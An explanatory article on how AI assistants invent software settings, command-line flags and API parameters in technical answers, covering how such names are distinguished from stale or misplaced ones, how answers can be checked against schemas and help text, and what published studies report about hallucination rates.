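# Invented software settings, command-line flags and API parameters in AI technical support answers

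## What is an invented setting, flag or parameter?

When people ask AI assistants how to configure software, the useful part of the answer is often a name they must type exactly, such as a setting, a command option or an input to a function. An invented name is a setting, flag, parameter, function or resource type that an assistant presents as real but that no version of the software has had. Researchers usually count it as a kind of hallucination, the general term for plausible but false output from a language model.

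In *LLM generated code with hallucinated predicate options*, a user on the forum for SWI-Prolog, a version of the programming language Prolog, reported that a model had put the line `db_attach('example.pl', [access(readonly)])` into a program. The function `db_attach` exists, but the option `access(readonly)`, which appears to stop anything from changing the database, does not. The program ran without an error, so anyone reading it could have believed that the database was protected. The user found the mistake only while debugging failing tests. This is called a silent failure, because the software reports no error but does not do what the user intended.

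### Keys, flags, parameters and schemas

Many programs read their settings from a configuration file, a text document that pairs names with values. Each name is a configuration key. In the line `ttl = 300`, the key is `ttl`, and the line lets other computers store an internet address for 300 seconds before they look it up again. Terraform, a widely used tool from HashiCorp, reads files containing lines like this and creates the servers, networks and cloud services they describe. This approach is called infrastructure as code. Terraform users call a key an "argument", a kind of cloud object a "resource type", and a named group of settings within a resource a "block". A plug-in called a provider connects Terraform to each vendor's services.

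A flag is an option the user adds to a typed command. In `terraform providers schema -json`, the flag is `-json`, which makes the command print its output in a format other programs can read.

An API is the set of functions or web requests through which one program uses another, and an API parameter is a named input to one of those functions or requests. Route 53, Amazon's service for internet addresses, has a parameter called `Type`, which a program might set to `CNAME`. AWS's *API ResourceRecordSet* lists every value allowed for `Type`.

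A schema is a machine-readable description of the names a piece of software accepts, where they can appear and what values they take. In a sample that Google hosts, one entry begins `"duration_seconds":{"type":"number"`. The entry applies only to a block called `assume_role` and marks the setting as optional, so a user can set `duration_seconds` to a number in that block or leave it out.

### Five faults that look alike

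When an administrator pastes in an assistant's answer and it causes an error or has no effect, they usually cannot tell what kind of mistake the answer contains. It may be an invented name, like the Prolog option or the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which a model wrote while updating some Android audio code. No version of the audio library has this constant. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written code, calls such inventions "phantom symbols".

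A stale name was valid in an earlier version but has since disappeared or changed. *Terraform Error*, from the network-access software company Twingate, explains that version 1.0.0 of the company's Terraform provider replaced the argument `group_ids` with a block called `access`. An answer that recommends `group_ids` was correct before that version and still is for customers who haven't upgraded.

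A misplaced name is a real name used in a command, block or call that does not accept it. In the version-control program Git, for example, the flag `--amend` works with the subcommand `git commit`, but `git --amend` fails.

An answer may also name a real setting but give it the wrong value. In Route 53, the `weight` setting controls how much traffic goes to each of several addresses. According to AWS's *Values specific for weighted alias records*, it takes a whole number from 0 to 255, so `weight = 300` is invalid.

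Lastly, a name can be real but undocumented, in which case the assistant has made no mistake. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) found in *LibEvoBench* that `torch.Size`, part of the machine-learning library PyTorch since its earliest releases, did not appear in the official documentation until version 2.4 in July 2024. Vendors sometimes leave names out on purpose. The help text for the coding tool Claude Code omits a few flags while the feature behind them is in preview, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

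A checker can also miss documented names. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) presents a program that compares commands with the flags it can extract from help text and manuals. On 1,986 valid commands, it raised 198 false alarms, all for real flags that the extraction had missed.

These faults need different remedies. The user has to replace a stale name, move a misplaced one or correct a wrong value. An undocumented name needs no change. An invented name may have no correct replacement, because the software may lack the feature the user wanted.

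### A real argument that looks invented

Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write Terraform files from 458 descriptions of infrastructure and ran Terraform's checks on the results. One error the paper prints comes from an `aws_route53_record`, the resource type for an address record in Route 53. The record was apparently a "weighted" one, since its label was `weighted_record`. Weighted records share a name and a type, and Amazon divides the traffic among them. Each record therefore needs its own identifier to distinguish it from the others, and the setting that AWS's *setIdentifier* describes provides it.

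The model wrote `set_identifier = "replica -1"` on line 41, and Terraform rejected the file with the message `An argument named "set_identifier" is not expected here`.

A reader who knows no Terraform would conclude that the model had made the argument up. The provider's documentation shows otherwise. Pulumi (2026), whose own infrastructure tool builds on the same provider, gives examples of weighted records in which `set_identifier` stands directly in the record, next to the block that holds the weight. OpenFabr's *route53 record*, a copy of the provider's reference page, likewise lists it among the record's own arguments, and lists only `weight` for the inner block. The difference comes down to one closing brace. Terraform accepts this arrangement:

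```
weighted_routing_policy {
  weight = 10
}
set_identifier = "replica-1"
```

It rejects this one:

```
weighted_routing_policy {
  weight         = 10
  set_identifier = "replica-1"
}
```

A post on HashiCorp's forum, *Not able to create the route53 weighted record same as aws console*, contains a record with the first arrangement, and Terraform created it. (The user's complaint was about something else: two addresses had ended up in one record instead of two.)

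The printed error therefore most likely occurred because GPT-4o put a real argument one level too deep. This is an inference, since Nekrasov and colleagues print only the offending line, and Terraform's message includes the outer resource and the line number but not the inner block. But the argument exists, and misplacing it is enough to produce the message.

The source code shows why the wording cannot settle the matter. In Debian's *structure.go*, the file that contains the message, the program compares the names in a block with that block's schema and reports any name the schema lacks as "not expected here". If the block accepts a similarly spelled name, the program adds a "Did you mean" suggestion. Otherwise, it checks whether the user meant to open a block of that name. This routine does not check earlier versions or the schema of the surrounding block. Twingate's customers therefore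 get the same message for the stale `group_ids` as a person who posted *An argument named "Upgrade_Policy_Mode" is not expected here* on HashiCorp's forum to ask where the option belonged.

Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 774 errors in their checks, of which 326 were arguments that Terraform did not allow. That group can include invented names, outdated names and valid names in the wrong place. To separate outdated knowledge from fabrication, they searched the provider's changelog from June 2017 to April 2025. They classed a name as outdated if the matching entry contained the word "deprecated", and as never documented otherwise. A current argument in the wrong block has no deprecation notice, so it would also be classed as never documented. That category therefore probably overstates how many names the model invented.

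Even the correct placement of `set_identifier` is valid only for Amazon. The cloud company K2 Cloud also has a provider with a resource type called `aws_route53_record`, but K2 Cloud's *route53 record* lists `set_identifier` as an unsupported attribute.

### Why this error is easy to count

Once the product and version are known, whether a setting, flag or parameter exists is usually a matter of fact, while the quality of technical advice is often a matter of judgement. The software accepts a finite set of names, which its makers have often published. For example, HashiCorp's *terraform providers schema command* describes a command that prints the whole set for the providers a user has installed. A reference list is the set of valid names used to check an answer, and it is taken from a schema, a library's function definitions or a program's help text. A validator is a program that checks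 a configuration or command against a schema without applying it.

Cipollone and colleagues assembled reference lists for 29 versions of three Python libraries, covering more than 16,000 functions and methods, and classified models' answers by lookup, without a human judge. They labelled a name "Unknown" if it appeared in none of the versions they tracked, which corresponds to an invented name. They labelled it "Anachronistic" if it existed only in another version, so this category includes names added after the version in question as well as outdated ones. "Invalid" covered functions that existed in the right version but were wrong for the task. Only 3.4% of the entries had conflicts between the documentation and the installed software that could not be resolved.

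A lookup cannot always show whether a setting or parameter exists. Some Python functions accept extra parameters that their definitions do not list, so a lookup can fail to find a parameter that works. Some network equipment vendors do not publish their configuration documentation, so outsiders have no list to check.

The reference material used to count errors can also help prevent them. Retrieval finds relevant documentation and adds it to the prompt before or while the model answers. A repair loop sends a validator's error message back to the model with a request for a corrected version.

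A lookup passes any answer whose names are all real, even if it describes them wrongly, and such errors seem to be more common than invented names. The audit in *DoGBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents write documentation for software users, found fabricated content such as invented flags in 6.1% of submissions and technical inaccuracies in 36.6%. In one case an agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a program for installing software on clusters of servers, uses Server-Side Apply by default for both installations and upgrades. Server-Side Apply is a real method and is the default for new installations, but software installed with Helm 3 keeps the older method unless the user switches. *DoGBench* classes this as an inaccuracy but notes that it could reasonably be called a hallucination.

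### Generated code and support conversations

Most of the measurements come from generated code or configuration. For example, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, 2026) gave models Python programming tasks and ran the resulting code against tests. Their "library hallucinations" include wrong data types as well as non-existent functions and parameters, so their totals cover more than invented names. Althoubi tested single shell commands and made the invalid ones by altering valid ones. Neither experiment involved a person asking for help.

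Such tests fix the product and version, but a person with a problem may mention neither. For *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, Nakamura and Eguchi (2026) gave 105 network engineers a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to use while building and running a large network for a trade fair in Japan. The engineers started 815 conversation threads in two weeks. In one, an engineer asked for the basic configuration commands for a Cisco 8000 series router. The chatbot answered as if the router ran the IOS XE operating system, but these routers run IOS XR, which has a different command structure, so the configuration was wrong. Someone who checked that answer against the list of IOS XE commands could have approved commands that the router would reject. Asking the user for the version may not be enough, because the models' accuracy did not improve when Cipollone and colleagues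 added the library version to their programming prompts.

Names are also harder to pick out of a conversation than out of a configuration file, where each name has a fixed position and a program can find it. In a chat, an assistant may write "turn on read-only access when you attach the database", and a checker must first work out what, if anything, the user would type.

The person who runs a suggested command may know too little to question it. In the longest exchange on a single topic in the trade-fair study, which had 42 prompts and replies, a junior engineer consulted the chatbot about each command while setting up a Cisco switch. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?* (2026) reports that assistants also give Mac users typed commands that few of them understand, and seldom explain the commands unless asked. The article examines five commands that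 ChatGPT recommended for checking a Mac's protection against malware and finds that none did what ChatGPT claimed. One searched the system log for the past 365 days, and ChatGPT said an empty result meant no malware had been removed in the last year. But the log went back only about a month on the author's Mac with the longest records, and checking the command against a list of valid flags would not have revealed the problem.

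Nakamura and Eguchi found that 213 of the 1,427 commands their chatbot itself ran on network equipment failed because of syntax errors. That total does not separate invented commands from other malformed ones, and it leaves out commands that the engineers typed in on the chatbot's advice.

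## How can an answer be checked against the software's real names?

A computer can look up a name in a list in a fraction of a second. Most of the work is choosing the right list, finding the names in the answer and deciding what a failed lookup means.

### The procedure

A person or program checking an answer starts by identifying the product and its version. For Terraform, the checker needs at least two version numbers, one for Terraform itself and one for each provider, because a new release of either can add or remove names. Models often write for an older version than the user has. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models used deprecated syntax for the AWS provider, and that CodeLlama 13B sometimes wrote for Terraform 0.11 or 0.12. A checker with only the newest list of names could reject outdated ones but could not tell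 whether they had ever been valid.

The next step is to extract the names from the answer. Splitting a command at every space is not enough, because a phrase in quotation marks counts as one item and `ls -lah` combines three flags, `-l`, `-a` and `-h`. In *KaliBench*, a test of commands for 1,642 security tools, Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) used the Python library `shlex`, which follows the shell's rules for quotation marks. They also treated the short and long forms of a flag as the same, so that a model was not marked down for choosing one over the other.

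In program code, the checker also has to work out what each name belongs to. One model wrote `CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=...)`, which gives a real word-counting tool an invented parameter, `punctuation_pattern`. A checker that Miranda-Pena and colleagues built from library documentation missed the error because it recognised a library call only when the call began with the library's name or usual abbreviation. This program had imported `CountVectorizer` directly, so the call had no such prefix.

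The checker then needs a reference list for the user's version, and preferably for earlier and later versions too. It has to test whether the software accepts each name where the answer puts it, which is easiest if the list stores every name with its full path. For the weighted address record described earlier, the list would contain `aws_route53_record / set_identifier` but not `aws_route53_record / weighted_routing_policy / set_identifier`.

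A name can fail a lookup even if the model didn't invent it. If the same version accepts the name somewhere else, it is misplaced. If an earlier version accepted it, it is stale, and if only a later version does, the user may need to upgrade. If none of the lists contains the name, it may still be real but undocumented, so someone has to search the source code or try the name on a test machine. Only a name that fails all of these checks is invented.

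Studies that stop checking early cannot separate misplaced names from invented ones. *Hallucination Inspector*, for example, defines misplaced and invented methods separately but reports them together, as 28 errors in one model's code, so readers cannot tell how many of the 28 exist elsewhere in Android.

### Where the reference lists come from

Terraform providers supply the most convenient lists, because each provider contains its own schema. Terraform can print the whole schema, and tfschema, a small open-source tool, can print the arguments of a single resource type. The schema also marks each name as required, optional or computed. The provider fills in the value of a computed name, such as `fqdn`, the full address of a Route 53 record. Terraform reports an error if a user tries to set `fqdn`, even though it is in the schema, so a checker should look at the marking as well as the name.

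Each release of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, includes descriptions of its configuration files. Validators commonly use these descriptions as JSON Schema, a general standard for describing structured documents. Two lines at the top of each Kubernetes file, `apiVersion` and `kind`, determine which schema applies. JSON Schema permits extra names unless the schema forbids them, so a file that sets `replica: 3` instead of `replicas: 3` can pass unless the validator runs in a strict mode. Organisations can also add their own kinds of object to Kubernetes, which the published schemas do not cover.

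For program code, the list can come from function signatures, which specify the parameters each function takes. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, used signatures to score answers to CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks. In each task, the model gets the opening lines of a program and a comment describing what the next line should do, and must complete a call to one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud libraries.

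To score the call, the researchers create a dummy function that has the real function's parameters but does nothing. In one task the right function was Amazon's `complete_lifecycle_action`, for which a dummy would look like this:

```
def complete_lifecycle_action(*, LifecycleHookName,
        AutoScalingGroupName, LifecycleActionResult,
        LifecycleActionToken=None, InstanceId=None):
    pass
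```

The model's call included a parameter named `LifecycleHookToken`, but the real name is `LifecycleActionToken`. Python therefore cannot match ("bind") the call to the dummy, even though the other three parameters are correct. The test needs no cloud account and cannot change anything. It applies to one version of a library at a time, and Jain and colleagues used version 1.34.108 of the Amazon library.

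A call that leaves out a required parameter fails to bind even if every name in it is real. A model may also choose a real function that does not suit the task. Of GPT-4o's failures on rarely used functions, 53% were calls to functions that do not exist, 34% were incorrect uses of the right function and 13% were calls to a real but wrong function. The binding test also does not check values, so a call with a correct parameter name and a nonsensical value passes.

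Command-line programs seldom have a schema, so an answer has to be checked against help text and manual pages, which are written for people and are often incomplete. In *The Command Line GUIde*, Kasibatla, Medleri Hiremath and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn the manual pages of 20 common programs into formal descriptions of the commands each program accepts, then tested the descriptions on more than 8,600 commands that people had posted online. The description of `head`, which shows the beginning of a file, covered 52.9% of the posted `head` commands. Many users type `head -8` to see eight lines, which the program accepts but its manual page does not mention. Adding this form by hand raised coverage to 97.1%. The same correction raised coverage for `tail`, which shows the end of a file, from 64.6% to 96.9%.

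### How well a help-text checker works

Althoubi used 9,930 commands for 482 tools to measure the effects of such gaps. One fifth of the commands, 1,986, were valid. Althoubi took these from tldr-pages, a collection of example commands that people write and maintain, and kept only those for tools installed on the test machine.

The other 7,944 commands were altered versions that should fail. Althoubi made 1,986 with each of four faults: a program that does not exist, broken syntax, an invalid long flag such as `--example`, and an invalid short flag such as `-e`.

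The checker runs three tests on every command. It uses `bash -n`, which reads a command without running it, to find broken syntax. It uses `which` to check whether the program is installed. It also compares each flag with the flags it has extracted from the tool's help text and manual page, keeping a separate list for each subcommand. If it finds no flags for a tool, it accepts any flag.

The checker rejected every command with a missing program or broken syntax, and 91.6% of those with an invalid flag. Overall, it rejected 95.8% of the invalid commands (its recall) and 10.0% of the valid ones (its false-positive rate).

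The recall figures largely follow from the design of the test. Althoubi used `which` and `bash -n` to confirm that the altered commands were invalid, and the checker runs the same two programs, so it could hardly miss those errors. Althoubi counted a flag as invalid if it was absent from the tool's help text and manual page, which is also where the checker gets its lists of valid flags. The checker should therefore miss an invalid flag only when it has no list for the tool. It had a list for 91.1% of the tools and caught 91.6% of the invalid flags, so the recall figure for flags mostly measures how many tools have readable help text. It does not show how many of the flags that models invent the checker would catch, because Althoubi tried only 42 commands written by a model, and all of them were valid.

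The false-positive rate is more informative, because people had written the valid commands without the checker in mind. The checker raised 198 false alarms, all for real flags missing from its lists. These were spread over 95 tools, with at most eight per tool, so fixing a few lists would not have helped much.

About 30% of the false alarms involved a single dash followed by several characters. This form is ambiguous because it is one flag in `find -name` but three in `ls -lah`. When Althoubi had the checker abstain on such cases, the false-positive rate fell to 7.0% and recall stayed the same. But recall could not have fallen, because none of the invalid flags in the test had that form. If a model invented a flag called `-recursive`, the modified checker would let it through.

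Althoubi recommends blocking a command when the program is missing or the syntax is broken, but only warning when a flag is not on the list. That seems right, given how often the list is wrong.

### Turning rejections into a rate

A false-positive rate of 10% distorts counts of invented names. Suppose a model writes 1,000 commands and 50 of them contain an invented flag. At Althoubi's rates, the checker would catch about 46 of the 50 but also reject 95 of the 950 valid commands, so about two thirds of its rejections would be wrong. A researcher who counted rejections would report that 14.1% of the commands contained an invented flag, when the true figure is 5%.

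A researcher who knows how often the checker errs can correct for this. Let *t* be the true share of bad commands, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of commands that the checker rejects, *p*, is then:

*p* = *r* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

*t* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, (0.141 − 0.100) / (0.916 − 0.100) gives 0.05, the true rate. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for cases where a language model is the judge, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a method for calculating the margin of error.

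The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the estimates of recall (*r*) and the false-positive rate (*f*). Althoubi gives a 95% confidence interval of 7.8% to 12.2% for the false-positive rate. An observed 14.1% corresponds to a real rate of about 7.5% if the true value is at the lower end of that interval, and about 2.4% if it is at the upper end. Uncertainty in recall adds to this.

The correction can also mislead when a researcher uses it to compare two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that one set of error rates may not suit both. For example, a model that often suggests obscure but real flags would cause more false alarms than one that mostly suggests common flags, and the extra false alarms would be counted as invented flags. The paper also shows that the resulting error grows as *r* and *f* get closer together.

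If the checker rejects fewer commands than its false-positive rate predicts, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, set the estimate to zero in such cases. This would happen with Althoubi's checker whenever it rejected less than 10% of the commands, so it is poorly suited to measuring a model that seldom invents flags. Checking the rejections by hand works better. In the example, a person who looked at all 141 would discard the 95 false alarms and report 4.6%, which is close to the true rate.

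Measuring the false-positive rate requires answers known to be correct, but even a benchmark's reference solutions can be unreliable. When Nekrasov and colleagues ran the reference solutions that came with their Terraform benchmark, only 59% passed the planning stage, in which Terraform works out what it would create. They had to correct the benchmark before using it to test anything else.

### Counting names or counting answers

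The same errors can produce very different percentages, depending on whether the researcher reports the share of names that are invented or the share of answers that contain an invented name. Suppose each name in an answer has a 3% chance of being invented, independently of the others. The chance that all five names in a five-name answer are real is 0.97 to the fifth power, or about 86%, so about 14% of such answers contain at least one invented name. With 20 names per answer, the figure is about 46%.

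Errors probably cluster rather than occur independently, because a model that does not know a library is likely to get several of its names wrong. In the most extreme case, the five names in an answer would always be all real or all invented, and only 3% of answers would contain an invented name. *Hallucination Inspector* found some clustering. One model's 51 pieces of Android code contained 43 non-existent or misplaced names, concentrated in 26 of the pieces.

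Some studies report invented names as a percentage of all errors. Nekrasov and colleagues counted 326 disallowed arguments, which made up 42% of all errors in their Terraform files. That percentage would rise if the model made fewer errors of other kinds, even if it invented no more arguments.

### Asking another model to judge

Building reference lists takes work, so many researchers ask a second language model whether the answer is correct. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, called Ciri. Ciri sends a model the configuration file, the product and version, and a few worked examples, and asks which settings are wrong. It repeats the question several times and keeps the most common answer. Using Claude 3 Opus, Ciri found 45 of 51 real configuration faults from open-source projects.

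The models' success depended heavily on the type of fault. Lian and colleagues scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision, the share of rejections that are right. For values that were malformed or out of range, the models averaged about 0.8. For settings that the version in question had removed or not yet added, the three models with detailed results scored between 0.12 and 0.36. These faults were the closest in the test to invented names, and they were among the models' lowest-scoring faults. The models were also more likely to reject well-known settings, whether or not they were faulty.

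*Hallucination Inspector* compared a judge directly with a list. The list came from the official description of Android's functions and constants, including those that one type of object inherits from another. The program reads a chain of calls from left to right. At each step it works out what type of object the previous call returned and checks that the next call exists for that type, so it can catch a real method attached to the wrong object.

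Everything the program rejected was wrong. It caught 73% of the faulty pieces of code from one model and 90% from another, and its misses were mostly calls with a real name but the wrong type of input. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, caught 67% and 56% respectively, and between a third and a half of its rejections were mistaken. Comparing the code with a correct solution did not work either. On a standard measure of similarity, one model's faulty code had a slightly higher median score than the rest of its code.

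The comparison covered only 51 tasks and somewhat favored the program, which had the whole Android reference. The judge received only the descriptions of the old and new functions and had to rely on memory for everything else.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran a larger comparison on Python code from six models. They checked the code with Pyright and Mypy, two widely used static analysis programs, which look for errors in code without running it. They also asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to judge whether the code would run. The table shows the share of library errors that Pyright and o3-mini caught on three sets of programming tasks, DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench. The larger models are Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the smaller ones are Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B.

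| Tasks | Pyright, larger models | o3-mini, larger models | Pyright, smaller models | o3-mini, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 75–85% | 26–29% | 39–52% | 45–78% |
| ODEX | 26–71% | 8–11% | 30–36% | 2–34% |
| BigCodeBench | 14–24% | 14–15% | 27–44% | 15–50% |

Pyright did as well as or better than the judge, o3-mini, on code from the larger models. The judge often did better on code from the smaller models, perhaps because their mistakes were more obvious. All these models are now old, and a current judge would probably do better than o3-mini.

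The high figures for static analysis are also inflated, because a tool can reject faulty code for the wrong reason. Miranda-Pena and colleagues manually checked 200 errors from each set of tasks. On DS-1000, Pyright or Mypy had flagged 56.7% of them, but only 37.6% for the right reason. On ODEX, the figures were 19.0% and 4.0%.

They also estimated that a static tool could catch at most 77% of the errors for DS-1000, 70.5% for ODEX and 48.5% for BigCodeBench. Some of the rest depend on data that the tool never sees. Others occurred because the task did not say what kind of input to expect, so the model had to guess, and a few were due to faults in the tests.

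This ceiling also covers wrong data types, so it should not be applied to invented names alone. Types are hard to check in Python because the language often leaves a value's type open until the program runs. A Terraform file is much easier to check, since each argument has a fixed place in a published schema. The limit on catching a misspelled or made-up argument there is more likely to be the quality of that schema.

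A model judge can approve invalid commands even when it has the documentation. In *KaliBench*, Li and colleagues gave a model the request, the command and the tool's manual, and asked whether the manual covered every flag and argument. They then ran the approved commands on an isolated machine and removed 11.95% of them because the tool did not exist or did not accept the arguments. A later review, which concentrated on commands that the best model had failed to reproduce, found that another 4.9% were invalid. Some of these had badly formed flags, such as `--g` instead of `-g`, which a simple lookup would have caught.

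A check of whether a flag exists should start with a lookup in the list of real names. A judge is useful for questions the list can't settle, such as whether a real flag does what the user wanted.

### A protocol for answers in prose

All of these tests used code, commands or configuration files. The protocol below adapts the procedure for technical support conversations, where names are harder to pick out.

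1. Record the product, version and operating system before reading the answer. If the user did not give a version, look for one in the answer. If there is none there either, test against every version the maker still supports, and count a name as missing only if it is absent from all of them.

2. Have two people separately write down exactly what the user would type, and where. They should include names in running text as well as those in code blocks. If the answer says only "turn on read-only access", they should record that it gives no name and leave it out of the count.

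3. Remove the names that the user is free to choose, such as file names, server addresses and the labels of Terraform resources. These will never appear in a reference list.

4. Look up every remaining name together with its position. For a command, include the subcommand.

5. Investigate every miss by hand. Support samples are usually small enough for this, and it avoids the false alarms that made the correction necessary. Search the rest of the reference list, then other versions, then the source code.

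6. Try unresolved names on a test machine, but do not treat the absence of an error as proof. The Prolog program described earlier accepted its invented option without complaint. The tester has to confirm that the setting changes what the software does.

7. Take a random sample of the names that passed and investigate them in the same way. This shows how many bad names the lookup let through, for example because the list came from the wrong version.

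8. Report invented, stale and misplaced names separately. For each, give the number of names checked, the number of answers, and the share of answers with at least one such name.

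## How often do models invent API calls and arguments?

Published rates range from about 2% to almost 90%. Part of this spread comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from what researchers asked for and what they counted as a mistake. Only one study used conversations about programming, which are closer to technical support.

### Familiar and unfamiliar functions

In 2024, Jain and colleagues reported results for twelve models on CloudAPIBench, the set of 622 Python tasks described earlier. They counted how often the name of each cloud function in the set appears in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code for training models. They classed a function as common if its name appeared more than 100 times, medium if 11 to 100 times and rare if 10 times or fewer. The table shows how often four of the models wrote a call that fitted the real function's signature.

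| Model | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| CodeGemma-2B | 79.51% | 26.67% | 4.49% |

The smallest model here is only 14 points behind GPT-4o on common functions, but it almost always fails on rare ones. GPT-4o also got most of the rare functions wrong, although it solved 90.2% of HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises.

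The earlier breakdown of GPT-4o's failures showed that an invalid call can also be a misuse of a real function. Based on that breakdown, GPT-4o called a non-existent function in about 33% of all the rare-function tasks. The figure would rise to 53% if it also included every misuse of the right function, some of which involved a made-up parameter.

The benchmark also contains many more rare functions than an ordinary program would. Its percentages work out to 205 common, 150 medium and 267 rare tasks. GPT-4o's overall score of 66% reflects that mix, and someone who asks only about popular services should expect a result nearer 94%.

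Private functions are the extreme case of rare functions, because no public training data contains them. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on 200 snippets from an internal Huawei project. Half the snippets needed a call to a third-party library, and half needed a call to a function written by Huawei's programmers. The models got 12.75% of the library calls wrong and 85.25% of the calls to Huawei's own functions. The larger models did only slightly better than the smaller ones.

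These percentages also include misuse of real functions. An example from a public Java project shows how a model arrives at a non-existent one. The code needed to check whether a character in a simulation would react to an event, and the model wrote `getReact()`, which didn't exist, instead of `willReact()`. This was a sensible guess, because the same part of the project had a function called `setReact`, and Java programmers usually pair a "set" function with a "get" function.

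An assistant faces the same problem when an administrator asks about a company's in-house deployment script. The four models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current models are much stronger. But even they have to guess the names in a private script unless they can read the file, as coding agents often can.

### Rates for parameters alone

Neither of those studies gives a separate rate for parameters. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025) came much closer in *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*. They wrote 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. Each task needs one request to one endpoint, which is a web address combined with a method such as GET or POST. All four services have a specification in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists the parameters each endpoint accepts.

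One task is to create a new calendar named "Example Calendar" in the Los Angeles time zone. In Google's API, the parameter for a calendar's name is `summary`, so a model that used `title` instead would fail. The researchers ran each model's JavaScript in a closed environment that caught the request before it reached the internet, then compared the request's parameters with the specification.

The open models had to rely on memory. Up to 31% of the parameter names they wrote were ones the endpoint did not accept, and up to 39% of the web addresses were also invalid.

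In a July 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, the same group (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues) tested 24 open models and counted answers instead of names. When the prompt already contained the right endpoint, an average of 39% of the answers had at least one parameter that was not in the specification. The average was 20% on 28 tasks that the researchers built from real programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

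The figure for real programs may be lower partly because they mostly used popular services. But several of the 28 tasks need no further parameters, so the model only has to close the bracket. The rate for real tasks that do need further parameters is therefore probably above 20%.

Supplying the endpoint may encourage mistakes. Maninger and colleagues suggest that a model given a fixed endpoint has to fill in parameters it may never have seen, whereas a model free to choose can pick an endpoint it knows, even if it is the wrong one. Many support questions resemble the fixed-endpoint case, because the user already has a particular command or request and wants to know what to add to it.

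There are two reasons not to treat 39% as the rate of invented parameters in assistants generally. The check rejects any name that the endpoint does not accept, so it also catches real names used in the wrong place, such as a parameter from a different Slack endpoint. The average also leaves out GPT-4o, which solved 58% of the original tasks when the models had to choose the endpoint themselves, compared with an average of 13% for the open models.

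### What "non-existent" can include

In Python tests by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, 8.1% to 40% of responses used "non-existent library features", according to the paper's abstract. The body of the paper has lower figures, from 5.4% to 22.2% of responses for the three small models. The 8.1% figure also appears there, but as a percentage of GPT-4's errors on one set of tasks, so the abstract may combine percentages of errors with percentages of responses.

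The paper gives no rate per response for the three larger models, but its other results allow an estimate for BigCodeBench, the largest of the three sets of tasks. Claude 3's code failed to run in 21.0% of cases, and 30.1% of its errors were library errors. Multiplying the two gives an estimated 6.3% of responses with library errors. The same calculation gives 8.0% for GPT-3.5 and 7.5% for GPT-4, and it reproduces the published rates for all three small models on this set.

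The paper illustrates the "imaginary features" behind these rates with four pieces of code, and none contains a name that never existed:

- `suffixes` is a real parameter in the data-analysis library pandas, but it belongs to the function that merges tables and the model gave it to the one that creates them. It is a misplaced name.
- `tf.Session` worked in the first version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow and is now stale.
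- `sklearn.externals.joblib` is also stale, because the makers of scikit-learn, another machine-learning library, removed it.
- `numpy_indexed` is a real package that anyone can install, but the test environment apparently lacked it.

In the sample the researchers checked by hand, unclear instructions about the input or output caused 34.1% of the library errors on BigCodeBench and 36.9% of those on ODEX. On DS-1000, where the instructions are much longer, the figure was 1.1%.

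### Programming questions over several turns

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested each model in 200 conversations that began with questions about Python, R, Scala and Elixir. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, which produced 600 responses per tested model. GPT-5-mini, with access to web search, flagged any response in which it found at least one package, installation command, function or parameter that did not exist.

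With reasoning on, 32.2% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were flagged. Web search cut this to 15.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate without search, 25.7%, and a slightly higher rate with it, 29.0%. Chance could explain a difference that small in 600 responses, so it does not show that search made Opus 4.5 worse. The results do suggest that search helped GPT-5.2 much more than Opus 4.5.

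Other models did worse, up to 74.6% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Invented function calls were more common than invented packages or installation commands. Results also varied by programming language, with GPT-5 without its reasoning mode having 28.7% of its Python responses flagged and 63.3% of its Scala responses. This fits the pattern for common and rare cloud functions.

The rate for programming fell as conversations went on, while the rate for legal, medical and research questions rose. Fan and colleagues explain that programming conversations tend to start with a request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention. Technical support often starts with a narrow question, so its rate might be closer to the rate in later programming turns.

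These percentages are probably higher than they would be for everyday questions. One opening question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a "gossip protocol", a way for servers to pass information to one another. If fewer than five exist, a model can list five only by making some up. The judge also had instructions to flag false claims about what a function does, even if every name was real.

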